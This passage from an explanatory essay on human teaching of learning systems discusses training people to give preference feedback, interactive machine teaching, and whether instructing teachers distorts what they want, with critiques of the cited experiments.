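The researchers report statistical significance for all six increases but for neither of the small decreases. However, the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the tests counted each person's roughly 50 choices separately. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or were inattentive. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining members of the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

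Regret training may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards, and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

Making people's choices fit the program's assumption usually helped it find a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour. But after people had learned to add up rewards, the program did worse in the original game than it did with untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to having too few pairs of paths in which one reached the destination early. Adding 50 such pairs, with artificial choices, improved the results.

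### Should the teacher or the algorithm adapt?

Designers can often change the program instead. I-SABL inferred what a teacher's silence meant, and Sophie's UNDO response made punishment do what people seemed to expect. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) say in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* that people should be able to teach without knowing anything about the algorithm. In their system for sorting students' questions, the teacher labels "How do I turn in an assignment?" as a question about submission, marks the important words and approves substitutes such as "submit". The program chooses which questions to show and turns each of the teacher's answers into about 16 training examples.

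With richer answers, the program's error rate was 14.9% lower, in relative terms, than with ordinary labelling for the same number of questions. But each question took four to eight times as long, and the only two teachers had co-written the paper and knew exactly how the system worked. So the experiment shows that richer answers can help a program learn, but it didn't test whether untrained people could give them.

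There are practical reasons to change the program rather than train the teachers. A designer changes the program once, while every new teacher needs training. People also forget steps, as the face teachers did, and what they learn may not suit the next machine. With the headset, people learned to make their demonstrations consistent, but in the 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues, the robot performed better when people varied theirs.

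The reason to train teachers is that they have information the program lacks. Cakmak and Thomaz give the example of a learner that has to find the dividing line between two categories. Suppose the line could be in any of 1,000 places. A teacher who knows where it is can show the nearest example on each side, and the learner needs only those two. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the possibilities each time, but it still needs about ten questions. Training teachers can also help when designers have no good model of how people teach, or when people differ too much for one model to fit them all. The results after two months suggest that training is most worthwhile for people who will teach the same kind of robot many times. The owner of a new household robot may not have the patience for the 90 practice demonstrations that the headset group completed.

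A more serious objection is that instruction may distort what people want. The risk depends on what the instruction changes. The people who taught with faces learned which examples to show, but the program attached the correct label to every face, so the instructions could not change the meaning of "angry". The people who rewarded the robot arm learned a formula that penalises large movements, because the researchers wanted smooth motion. A teacher who preferred a fast arm would have learned to give rewards that went against their own wishes.

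Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction makes sense because a person can accurately report which path has the higher score so far while preferring the other path, as long as the program treats the answer only as a report of the score. Many participants seem to have done so. People trained to choose the path with the higher total averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that it was the better path, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret.

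But the experiments could not test whether instruction changes what people want, because the researchers had told everyone how many points everything was worth. People who compare two pieces of advice from a language model have no point values to go by. A question about which has "better immediate outcomes" may lead them to give less weight to later consequences that they care about, and their answers would not show whether they had changed their minds or only answered a narrower question. Researchers could test this by letting people choose their own goals, instructing only half of them, and later asking all of them, without special wording, whether the trained machine does what they wanted.

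The teacher and the program can also share the work. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that teachers in the face task give only the first two examples, which they usually got right. The program would then change one feature at a time and ask whether the face was still angry. The teacher's two examples would narrow 43 million possible rules to four, and the program would keep track of which features it had already changed.
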